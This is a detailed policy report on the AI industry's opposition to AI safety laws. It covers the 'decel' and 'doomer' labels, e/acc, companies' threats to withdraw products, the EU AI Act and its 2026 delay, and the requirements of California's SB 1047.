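# Industry opposition to AI safety laws: the "decel" label and threats involving customers

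## The labels, the threats and the people who use them

Since 2023, legislators in Europe, California, New York and Washington have proposed laws meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, and much of the AI industry has opposed them. The laws mostly concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which lawmakers usually define by the computing power used to train them. Companies and investors have argued that the laws would slow innovation. Some have called the laws' supporters "doomers" or "decels", and some have said that customers would lose products or come to harm if a law passed. In response, supporters have spent money, lobbied and given their opponents labels too.

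### The parties

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train AI models and would carry most of the duties that safety laws create. Nvidia designs the chips that developers train on, so export rules matter more to it than safety plans do. Venture capital firms own stakes in young companies that build on the models. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), founded by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, has been the most active of these firms in the disputes. Y Combinator, which funds and coaches start-ups, has often sided with it. Trade groups lobby for many companies at once, so a company can oppose a bill through one without signing anything itself.

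The other side includes research and advocacy groups such as the Center for AI Safety, and legislators such as Scott Wiener. As a California state senator, Wiener wrote SB 1047, a much-disputed 2024 bill. He won a seat in Congress in November 2026.

The AI industry is divided over safety laws. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, sorts American AI politics into six camps and finds AI company money in more than one. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave it another $25 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose network wants binding rules for frontier developers. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, likewise describes a range of competing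 voices rather than the two opposing sides that the labels suggest.

### Effective accelerationism and the word "decel"

"Decel" is short for "decelerationist", and the label came from people who called themselves accelerationists. In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes the announcement and the baffled replies to it. The name "effective accelerationism" is a pun on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much effort into preventing an AI catastrophe. Forbes later revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian quantum computing engineer.

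*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, July 2022) sets out the doctrine, starting from physics. Following the physicist Jeremy England, Jezos and bayeslord argue that life arose because matter tends to arrange itself to capture and dissipate energy. In their view, intelligence extends the same process, and so do markets, which move resources toward the organizations that use them best. They argue that top-down control goes wrong because regulators have incomplete information and a crude model of a chaotic system. They also argue that it slows progress by making firms more alike. For this they cite Fisher's theorem from genetics, which states that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it. They conclude that the whole process should be sped up.

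The argument is weakest where it moves from genes to firms. Competition among companies selects for profit, and profit leaves out harm to outsiders, which is the usual reason for a safety law. Dodds reports in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* that England's theory is itself contested. Even if the theory is right, it is hard to see why thermodynamics should determine what people ought to do. Many supporters don't rely on it. The venture capitalist Nick Davidov told Dodds that e/acc simply means creating enough value to fix the problems that progress causes, and this modest version is probably more influential in policy.

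*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argues against "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists" but does not use the word "decel". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at any task.) The short form was in use by early October 2023, when the Noahpinion blog essay *Don't be a decel* explained it as derogatory e/acc slang. The essay's main targets were campaigns against vaccines and solar power. AI came third, and the essay treated job loss as the main fear about it and gave extinction half a sentence.

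Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" about two weeks later, on October 16, and it spread the idea well beyond Twitter. It included the line "Our enemy is deceleration, de-growth, depopulation", one of the few still legible in a blacked-out copy by the artist Grosser. Andreessen also wrote that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives", and he called deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder", as Fortune (2023) reported. He counted the people AI might save but left out those it might kill, whose number is in dispute. A 404 Media reporter who objected to the manifesto expected to be called a "decel" for doing so.

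On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Accelerationists read the dismissal as sabotage by people afraid of AI. Lichtenberg (2023) reported in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* that Andreessen posted "E/acc!" and Verdon wrote that nobody would trust effective altruists and "Doomers" again. Pirate Wires' *OpenAI, the Complete Story* called board member Helen Toner the "decel queen of darkness".

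Altman's firing made the labels famous, but it is a poor example of what they describe, because the board probably didn't fire him over existential risk. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk played little part in the decision, and that the directors feared Altman was gathering power and escaping their oversight. This is a single anonymous source who, being close to the board, has obvious reasons to say so. However, staff had separately accused Altman of dishonest behavior, which fits the same account.

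### Doomers, decels and Washington

A doomer, in the sense used here, thinks AI may cause human extinction or another catastrophe, while a decel wants AI progress slowed, or is accused of wanting it. Neither position implies the other. Somebody who fears mass unemployment may want a slowdown without expecting extinction. Three months before he served briefly as OpenAI's chief executive during the crisis, Emmett Shear posted that he was a doomer and yet "basically e/acc on literally everything" except building human-level AI (Dazed, 2023). Studio Dirt also lists "safetycels", who want safety first. *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI*, a hostile account, groups "safetyists", "decels", "doomers" and effective altruists together as one bizarre class, but concedes that the groups do not fully overlap.

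The word "decel" is also ambiguous. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) defines a decel by belief, as someone who thinks technology is moving so fast that people should deliberately slow it down. *Don't be a decel* defines the term by effect, saying that most decels would not think of themselves that way but that their attitudes "end up working in that direction". Someone who supports a reporting requirement but wants AI built quickly is not a decel by the first definition, but might be by the second, depending on whether reporting slows anything. The dictionary's example, from a TechCrunch article of November 20, 2023, does not quite fit its definition, since it describes decels as people who still favor building AI and "just want to be more careful about it".

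"Decel" can describe the effect of someone's actions even when that person favors fast AI development. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applied the word to Donald Trump, though *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) summed up his attitude to AI as "all gas, no brakes".

In official Washington, "doomer" has been more prominent than "decel". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by $1 billion, Roytburg (2025) reported. In December 2025, as the administration moved against state AI laws, Sacks dismissed criticism as a distraction created by doomers "who want all progress to stop", according to an AFP story carried by SpaceDaily. Nvidia used the word in 2025 against supporters of a chip export bill. By September 2026, a critic of the industry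 was using it for the heads of AI companies. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026), written in the week that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, called them "doomer CEOs" and judged their warnings a misdirection.

### Four positions under one label

In his phrase about stopping all progress, Sacks attributes the most extreme view to every critic. The actual proposals differ in what they require of developers and in when the state may intervene.

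| Position | What the developer must do | When the state can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish safety plans and report incidents | When a report is missing or false |
| Liability | Pay for harm that its carelessness caused | Usually after the harm |
| Approval before release | Pass a test or obtain a license | Before the public gets the model |
| Slowing development | Train less, later or not at all above some limit | Before or during training |

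A transparency law lets a developer release whatever it likes as long as it tells the truth about what it did. Liability leaves the same freedom but makes the developer pay for misusing it. Only an approval system lets an official block a particular model, and even that system could in principle approve every model quickly. Bernie Sanders's proposal to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence differs from all three. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) covers both his demand and a much milder one from the governance expert Nuala O'Connor, who sees bipartisan support for independent testing and for reports on safety plans and incidents.

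Some people hold one of these positions and reject another. In October 2024 Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo published a joint proposal in *Time*, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI that year, alarmed at where the technology was heading. Ball, a policy analyst, had opposed SB 1047 and later argued publicly against banning superintelligence. Yet they agreed that developers should disclose what their most advanced systems can do, publish their reasoning about safety and protect whistleblowers. The word "decel" would mean little if it covered Ball, who went on to help draft the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan. Sacks co-authored the plan, which called for removing "onerous regulation", as quoted by the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence in government.

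People can want a way to slow AI later while developing it quickly now. In 2023 Altman recommended licenses for AI systems above a certain level of capability (Fortune, 2023) while running the company that had set off the commercial race. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government for the means to slow AI if that became necessary, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026).

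Even if all four positions would slow AI development, accepting a delay to get a safeguard is different from wanting the delay itself, and the "decel" label obscures that difference. Accelerationists can reasonably reply that every one of these laws takes staff time, brings lawyers into engineering decisions and may delay a launch, so the four positions could differ only in how much they slow things down. They can also argue that a reporting requirement creates an office to read the reports, and that office may later ask for stronger powers. Assessing these arguments requires evidence about how much staff time and delay such laws have caused and whether stronger laws followed.

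### Name-calling from the safety side

Critics of the industry also use hostile language. *Lies and deception*, an attack on Andreessen Horowitz's campaign against SB 1047, says that the firm had earlier "lied in an effort to avoid AI regulation". The charge refers to a 2023 letter to President Biden, in which the firm claimed that the "black box" nature of AI models, meaning that nobody can properly explain how they reach their outputs, had been resolved. The claim was plainly false, and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later retracted it. But it was a lie only if the people who wrote it believed it was false, and the retraction doesn't show whether they did.

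Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Dodds that e/acc is a "balm" for researchers who earn obscene sums by automating other people's jobs. This may be true of some of them, but a claim about their motives does not refute their argument about markets.

By 2026 the language had spread to election campaigns. Annie Andrews, a Democratic Senate candidate in South Carolina, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC with money from AI industry employees and a teachers' union, said its goal was to "make AI money politically toxic". Gage classes the Alliance as populist, but a widely used spending tracker lists it as "pro-safety". So the safety camp, too, gets credit and blame for allies whose main complaint isn't about safety.

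### Who gains from a rule: capture and preemption

A more serious suspicion is that companies seek regulatory capture, meaning they shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit, for example to burden smaller rivals. Andreessen made this the center of his case in June 2023, using a comparison from the economist Bruce Yandle. When the United States banned alcohol, sincere Baptists supplied the moral argument and bootleggers profited from selling illegal liquor. In AI, Andreessen said, the Baptists are "naive ideologues" who fear the technology, and the bootleggers are "cynical operators" who would profit from rules that keep competitors out. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes his conclusion that the bootleggers win. Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the comparison on a podcast that July.

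The capture argument has some merit. Compliance costs are partly fixed, so they weigh more on a company of twenty people than on one of twenty thousand, and in 2023 a market leader was asking for licensing. But the fact that a company would profit from a law is no reason to think the law's safety advocates are mistaken, and the law may still prevent deaths. Legislators can also exempt small developers, so a claim of capture has to be checked against the thresholds in the bill.

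People who want fewer rules can capture policymakers too. The Revolving Door Project points out that 12 of the 13 members of the President's science and technology council, which Sacks was chosen to co-chair in March 2026, are industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), writing from the left, suggest in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic's heavy spending, rather than safety, could be the real reason for talk of a slowdown. They would prefer that officials use existing laws.

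Preemption, the other recurring legal idea, means that a federal law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. Congress can also close a whole subject to the states, or set a minimum and let states add to it. Leading the Future wants one federal law to preempt the states, and the usual argument is that a developer cannot sensibly build one model to meet fifty sets of rules. That argument is strongest when Congress offers a federal standard in place of the state laws. If Congress only forbids the states to act, the developer has no standard to meet at all. The practical question in each dispute is therefore whether Congress is offering a federal standard or only a ban on state action.

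### Three tactics that involve customers

Customers enter these disputes in three ways.

A *customer-harm claim* is a statement that a law would hurt the people or firms that use or build on AI models. Andreessen's line about lost lives is an extreme case. A more ordinary one appears in a letter against SB 1047 that Y Combinator organized. In the letter, quoted in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, start-up founders said developers "could go to jail" for failing to foresee misuse. These are factual claims about a law's effects, which anyone can test by reading the bill.

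A *withdrawal threat* is a company's statement that it will leave a place, or withhold a product there, because of a law. The term covers both sincere announcements and bluffs. The outcome depends partly on what the company chooses to do, so readers can't predict it from the bill alone.

*Customer pressure* means punishing a company for its policy position through action by or against its customers. A government might forbid its contractors from buying from a developer that has displeased it, or buyers might cancel contracts in protest. The company loses revenue even though no law has changed, and this is the only one of the three tactics that doesn't require anyone to say anything about a bill.

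### Warnings and threats

When a company tells a legislature "If this passes, we will stop selling here," it may be giving a warning or making a threat. How to tell the two apart is an old problem in the philosophy of coercion. Roughly, a warning predicts what will follow from an act, and a threat announces a penalty that the speaker controls.

Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) gives the standard analysis. One person coerces another out of an act by threatening to bring about some consequence if the other performs it. The speaker must intend the threat to prevent the act, the consequence must make the act substantially less attractive, and the other person must hold back at least partly to avoid the consequence. Someone who tells a driver that the bridge ahead has collapsed also makes driving on less attractive, but this is not a threat, because the speaker would not do anything in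 response if the driver went ahead.

However, control alone cannot show whether a company is making a threat when it says it may leave a market, because the company always makes that decision itself, even when staying would ruin it. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) gives a stricter definition, in which a threat commits the speaker to do something they would rather not do if the moment came. If the speaker would do it anyway, the announcement only conveys information.

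In an invented example, a developer earns $100 million a year in a state. If a bill would cost it $130 million a year there, it would lose money by staying, so saying it will leave is a warning. If the bill would cost only $20 million, leaving would forgo $80 million a year, so saying it will leave is a threat, and quite possibly a bluff. The developer might still leave to deter other states from passing similar bills. That would make the threat credible, but it would still be a threat, because the developer would be leaving to influence legislators elsewhere.

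American labor law makes nearly the same distinction between predictions and threats. In *NLRB v. Gissel Packing* (1969), the Supreme Court allowed an employer to predict that a union would force a plant to close if the prediction was based on objective facts and concerned consequences beyond the employer's control. The employer could not present its own retaliation as a prediction. No comparable rule applies to companies when they talk to legislators.

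A withdrawal threat need not be wrong, either. Nozick judges whether a consequence makes someone worse off by comparing it with the normal or morally expected course of events, and these two baselines lead to different conclusions here. Customers who have the product today normally expect to keep it, but a company, like any shopkeeper, generally has no duty to sell in California or in France. The stronger objection is that the penalty for legislators' decisions falls on others, such as a hospital or a small software firm that has built its work around the model and had no vote on the bill.

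Outsiders seldom see the figures that would show whether a company would really leave over a law, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. A company sounds more credible if it explains which clause it cannot meet and what compliance would cost than if it only gives a departure date. Its conduct elsewhere is better evidence. A developer that already sells under an equally strict rule in another country has shown that it can operate under one. What the company does after the law passes is better evidence still, but legislators often soften a bill before passing it, so a company that stays under the weaker version may have been telling the truth about the original.

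## The European AI Act: threats to leave and products held back

The European Union's AI Act, which applies in 27 countries, is the main case of companies threatening to leave a market over an AI law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, then negotiated the text, and the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024.

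The Commission's proposal sorted AI by use. It banned a few practices and put most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls part of a medical device. Makers of these systems would have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. ChatGPT, released nineteen months after the proposal, did not fit this scheme because the same chatbot can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants. Much of the lobbying in 2023 was about how to treat such general-purpose models, which lawmakers at first called foundation models.

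### OpenAI's threat and its reversal

On May 24, 2023, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," he said, adding that there were technical limits to what was possible. According to *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023), his main objection was to the "high risk" category, which might have covered ChatGPT and GPT-4. OpenAI had long argued that a general-purpose system is not high-risk in itself.

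The fear had some basis, because the Council's draft of December 2022 would have extended high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that people could use for high-risk purposes. But two weeks before Altman spoke, Parliament's committees had voted for a separate, lighter set of duties for foundation models. Altman did not name a requirement that OpenAI could not meet. He also seemed to expect a softer law. According to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*, he told Reuters that the draft would be "overregulating" but that he had heard it was "going to get pulled back".

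Lawmakers reacted angrily, and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, said they would not be blackmailed, The Decoder (2023) reported. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, defended the draft, saying it dealt with risks and left room for innovation, according to ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations* (2023). On May 26 Altman tweeted that OpenAI "of course" had no plans to leave.

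Altman had originally warned that OpenAI would leave only if it could not comply, so the tweet did not strictly contradict him. But nobody had changed the draft between Wednesday and Friday, so any requirement that OpenAI could not meet would still have been there. The Decoder thought it obvious that OpenAI would never give up a market of more than 500 million customers to Google. Parliament approved its version in June with the foundation-model duties intact, and OpenAI announced a Dublin office that September.

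### The executives' letter

On June 30, 2023, more than 150 executives published a letter against Parliament's version of the AI Act. They included leaders from Siemens, Renault and Heineken, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun (Shin, 2023, *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’*). In the *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, they wrote that the draft would "jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty" without dealing effectively with the challenges. Their main objection was that Parliament would regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases".

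One of the organizers was Cédric O, a former French digital minister, who said that Parliament had replaced a risk-based approach with a technology-based one. His objection has some merit, because the risk depends partly on how a model is used. A bank that uses a model to refuse loans creates much more risk than a brewery that uses the same model to write advertisements, and the bank knows more than the developer about what it is doing with the model. But more than fifty AI experts and institutions had argued that April against exempting general-purpose models, because a firm that rents access to a model cannot inspect its training data or repair its flaws. The two arguments suit different kinds of harm. A bank is well placed to check its own lending decisions for discrimination, but only the developer can find out before release whether a model helps people build weapons.

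The executives also warned that companies could move their work out of Europe, Silicon Republic reported. This was closer to a prediction than a threat, since most of the signatories ran businesses that would buy AI and were describing what model developers and investors might do. Siemens, Renault and Heineken stayed. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members steering the bill through Parliament, replied that the signatories had listened to a few interested parties and had not read the text carefully. He was at least partly right about the interested parties, since Cédric O advised Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that April to build foundation models, and held shares in it.

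### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments

Mistral and its German counterpart, Aleph Alpha, had their governments' support, so they did not need to threaten to leave. They argued that the law should regulate applications and mostly not the underlying models. They said heavy obligations on models would crush young European developers and leave the market to American companies with large legal departments.

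In November 2023 French and German negotiators, backed by Italy, rejected the tiered rules for foundation models that Parliament wanted, and the talks nearly collapsed. The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", at first without penalties. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman the same week, and Parliament's negotiators cited his dismissal in arguing against the three governments. *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023), a Reuters story carried by Fortune, quotes Brando Benifei, who led the talks with Tudorache, as saying that Europe could not rely on "voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders".

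The compromise of December 2023 gave each side part of what it wanted. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, summarize its training data and have a copyright policy. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard against theft. Developers who openly release models below that threshold are exempt from much of the paperwork, which suited Mistral. Self-regulation survived only as a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the binding rules.

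This lobbying probably changed the Act more than Altman's remark did, although the three governments had their own industrial ambitions and might have resisted anyway. In February 2024, weeks after national governments had endorsed the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included an investment. Several members of Parliament felt they had made concessions for European independence and an American company had benefited. Mistral could fairly answer that a start-up has to get computing power and customers wherever it can.

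### Products held back, and under which law

From 2023 onward, companies kept AI products out of Europe. In the best-known cases, the companies or regulators were arguing about other laws, though commentators often blamed the AI Act.

| Product | Law at issue | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | Privacy law | Reached the EU in July 2023, about two months after its wide release |
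| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | Competition law | Reached European iPhones in spring 2025 |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models, 2024 | Privacy law | License terms excluded EU companies in 2024 and again in 2025 |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator, 2024 | Unclear | Reached the EU after less than three months; also late in Britain, which has no AI Act |

Apple cited the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, as its reason for withholding the features, according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. The law requires Apple to let rivals' products work with its own, which Apple said could weaken users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, took the decision as an open admission that the features would shut out competitors.

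Meta's holdback was the most serious, because European firms lost something they wanted to build on. In July 2024 Meta said it would release a multimodal Llama model, which handles images, video and sound as well as text, but not in the EU, because of the "unpredictable nature" of regulation there. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the dispute concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, not the AI Act, which was still being completed. Meta had planned to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It had sent Europeans more than two billion notices about opting out and briefed regulators months ahead. Regulators then told it to pause and sent dozens of questions.

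Meta's complaint about slow and late answers seems reasonable on that account, and Meta also pointed out that Google and OpenAI were already training on European data. Yet Meta planned to launch in Britain, where privacy law is nearly identical to the GDPR. It said the difference was that EU regulators took much longer to interpret the same rules. If so, Meta objected more to the regulators' pace than to the law.

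Privacy law also explains why Meta paused training better than it explains why Meta withheld the finished model. Meta was still offering Europeans a larger, text-only Llama, so it evidently thought it could lawfully release some models there. Pictures of identifiable people may raise harder privacy questions than text, but Meta did not make that case in detail. European companies could not use the withheld models, though others could download them freely, and Axios noted that firms elsewhere might be unable to sell products built on them in Europe.

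Meta carried out this threat. In the license for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, it withheld the multimodal versions from people and companies based in the EU, though Europeans could still use finished products that contained them. The Llama 4 license of April 2025 had the same exclusion.

### The code of practice

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. Three weeks earlier, the European Commission had published the code of practice, which independent experts wrote after consulting companies and civil society. According to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), signing is voluntary and gives developers a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while a third, on safety and security, is only for the few whose models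 pose systemic risk.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) also quotes a claim of harm to customers, that the code would "stunt European companies looking to build businesses on top of" frontier models.

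Kaplan's public statement did not identify the measures he objected to, which makes the second charge hard to check. He had a point about uncertainty. Only an official technical standard gives a company a legal presumption that it is complying, and EU legislators later described codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and granting no such presumption. A developer could sign the code, follow every measure and still have to show that it was complying with the law. The Commission replied that signatories would get more legal certainty than companies that proved compliance in other ways. Although the code was voluntary, companies that did not sign could expect more inspections.

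Most of Meta's competitors signed the code anyway. Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies on the first list, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Anthropic also signed. Google signed but complained that parts of the code might depart from EU copyright law, slow approvals or expose trade secrets. According to TechInformed, Elon Musk's xAI accepted the safety chapter but rejected those on copyright and disclosure as "overreach", and no Chinese developer signed.

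Meta refused without threatening to withdraw, and it still had to obey the Act. De Biase (2026) reported in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* that in August 2026 Meta accepted a separate European code on labeling AI-generated content. In November 2026 the Commission confirmed that Meta had told it of plans to launch its Muse AI agent in the EU, according to *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν* (Κωστάκη, 2026).

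### "Stop the clock"

By mid-2025, industry wanted a delay more than it wanted different rules. In June the trade group CCIA Europe, whose members include Google, Apple and Meta, urged EU leaders to "stop the clock" on the Act. In July the heads of more than forty European companies asked for a two-year delay. Catenaa's *Meta Won’t Sign EU AI Agreement Due To Add Of Uncertainities* (2025) lists Airbus and the chip-machine maker ASML among them. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* also lists Mistral, which still signed the Code of Practice a few weeks later.

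They argued that the EU's digital laws overlapped, that several were unclear and that companies could not prepare for requirements nobody had yet spelled out. This last point was strongest for high-risk systems. The Act sets broad goals for these, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves European standards bodies to turn the goals into tests that an engineer can run, but those bodies had not yet produced the standards.

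A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered in July that "there is no stop the clock". But a month earlier Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital policy commissioner, had declined to rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards were not ready. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 competitiveness report had become a guide for EU policy, called for a pause on the high-risk rules. The French and German leaders asked for a year's delay on November 18.

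The next day, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the "digital omnibus on AI". An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once. The rules would start some months after the Commission decided that standards and guidance were ready, or on fixed final dates, whichever came first.

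### The final text of the digital omnibus

Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for. Their talks overran a late-April target because they disagreed about AI in products that already have their own safety laws (Mondaq, 2026). Parliament adopted the agreed text on June 16, 2026 (European Parliament, 2026), and the Council followed on June 29. According to the law firm Garrigues, the amendment was published on July 24 and took effect on July 27. Companies with high-risk systems had been due to comply six days later.

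The dates below come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and from a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
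| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |

The omnibus also made some permanent changes. Companies must now "support" their staff's AI literacy, whereas the original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level of it. Machinery moves largely out of the AI Act and under its own safety law, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements by August 2028. The delay also matters beyond its sixteen months, because a company that sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the new date in December 2027 may generally keep selling that model without meeting the rules for as long as the design stays the same. This gives companies a reason to launch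 before the deadline and then leave the design unchanged.

Even so, the National Law Review calls it a mistake to treat the omnibus as a broad pause. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, which use AI to assess borrowers, welcomed the extra time on high-risk systems but from August 2026 still had to tell customers when they were talking to a chatbot.

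Civil society groups had opposed the delay from the start. In November 2025 more than a hundred of them, together with trade unions, called the Commission's wider plan to loosen digital laws the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Legislators wrote that they were easing compliance "without reducing the level of protection", but the groups' best argument is that a job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring system in early 2027 will lack safeguards that the original Act would have provided. Some critics of the Act were disappointed too. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", arguing that the demands on high-risk systems remain excessive and that the EU has only given itself more time.

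### What caused the delay

In the preamble to the omnibus, legislators blame the delay on late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The record supports this explanation, though legislators who had just given industry more time had an obvious interest in offering a technical one. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission asked the standards bodies for high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The first finished standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, when the others were still in development. Had the original date held, the high-risk rules would have applied to companies before any of the standards was finished. The Commission was also late with its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The Act required it to publish them by February 2026, but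 they were still in draft when the omnibus came out in July, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

Late standards made a delay reasonable but not inevitable. Companies may comply without them, and developers of general-purpose models have had to do so since August 2025, with the code of practice as a substitute. The Commission could have written a similar stopgap for high-risk systems. It already knew the standards were late when it ruled out a pause in July 2025. The bigger change between July and November was political, as Draghi, the French and German governments and many large European employers pressed for relief. The lighter literacy duty and the special treatment of machinery have little to do with missing standards and look more like the results of ordinary lobbying.

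Withdrawal threats probably contributed little to the delay. Altman made his more than two years before the proposal and took it back within days. Meta carried out its threat, but over privacy law. Stronger evidence is that legislators did not change the start date for the duties on general-purpose models, which frontier developers had complained about most. The Commission's power to fine those developers began on schedule in August 2026. The delay mainly benefited banks, employers, manufacturers and the firms that sell them high-risk software, few of which had threatened to leave.

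Threats to leave and decisions to hold back products may have helped indirectly, by adding to a general worry that Europe was missing out on AI. President Trump's threat in August 2025 to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies may also have influenced the Commission. Both influences are hard to measure, but if American pressure had been decisive, the duties on general-purpose models would have been the most likely to be dropped. Legislators have told the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time "to avoid further delays". If it fails, companies will be able to ask for another delay in 2027 on the same grounds.

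## California's SB 1047 in 2024: claims about jail, start-ups and open models

Opponents of California's Senate Bill 1047 mostly made claims about the bill itself, such as who would have to obey it and who could go to prison, whereas some companies in Europe had warned that they might leave. Anyone could check the claims about the bill against its text. Scott Wiener introduced it on February 7, 2024, with three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Legislators amended it ten times before the final vote, according to the legislation tracker LegiPlex, so some objections were right about one version but wrong about the next.

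### What the bill required

Every version of the bill targeted catastrophes, which it called critical harms. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included damage on that scale by a model acting largely on its own, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime.

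The first version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It also covered models likely to perform about as well, whatever they cost to train. Before training began, the developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, meaning one that would make a critical harm much easier to cause. Developers that could exclude this were exempt from most of the other duties. Others could still go ahead unless an unreasonable risk remained, but they had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety plan and report yearly to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

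The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped that opening decision and gave every covered model the same duties. It required developers to publish their safety plans with secrets removed, test models before release, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The bill combined transparency with liability and did not require a license or approval before release.

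Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers could report a violation to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, and the developer could not punish them. The same protection applied if they had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

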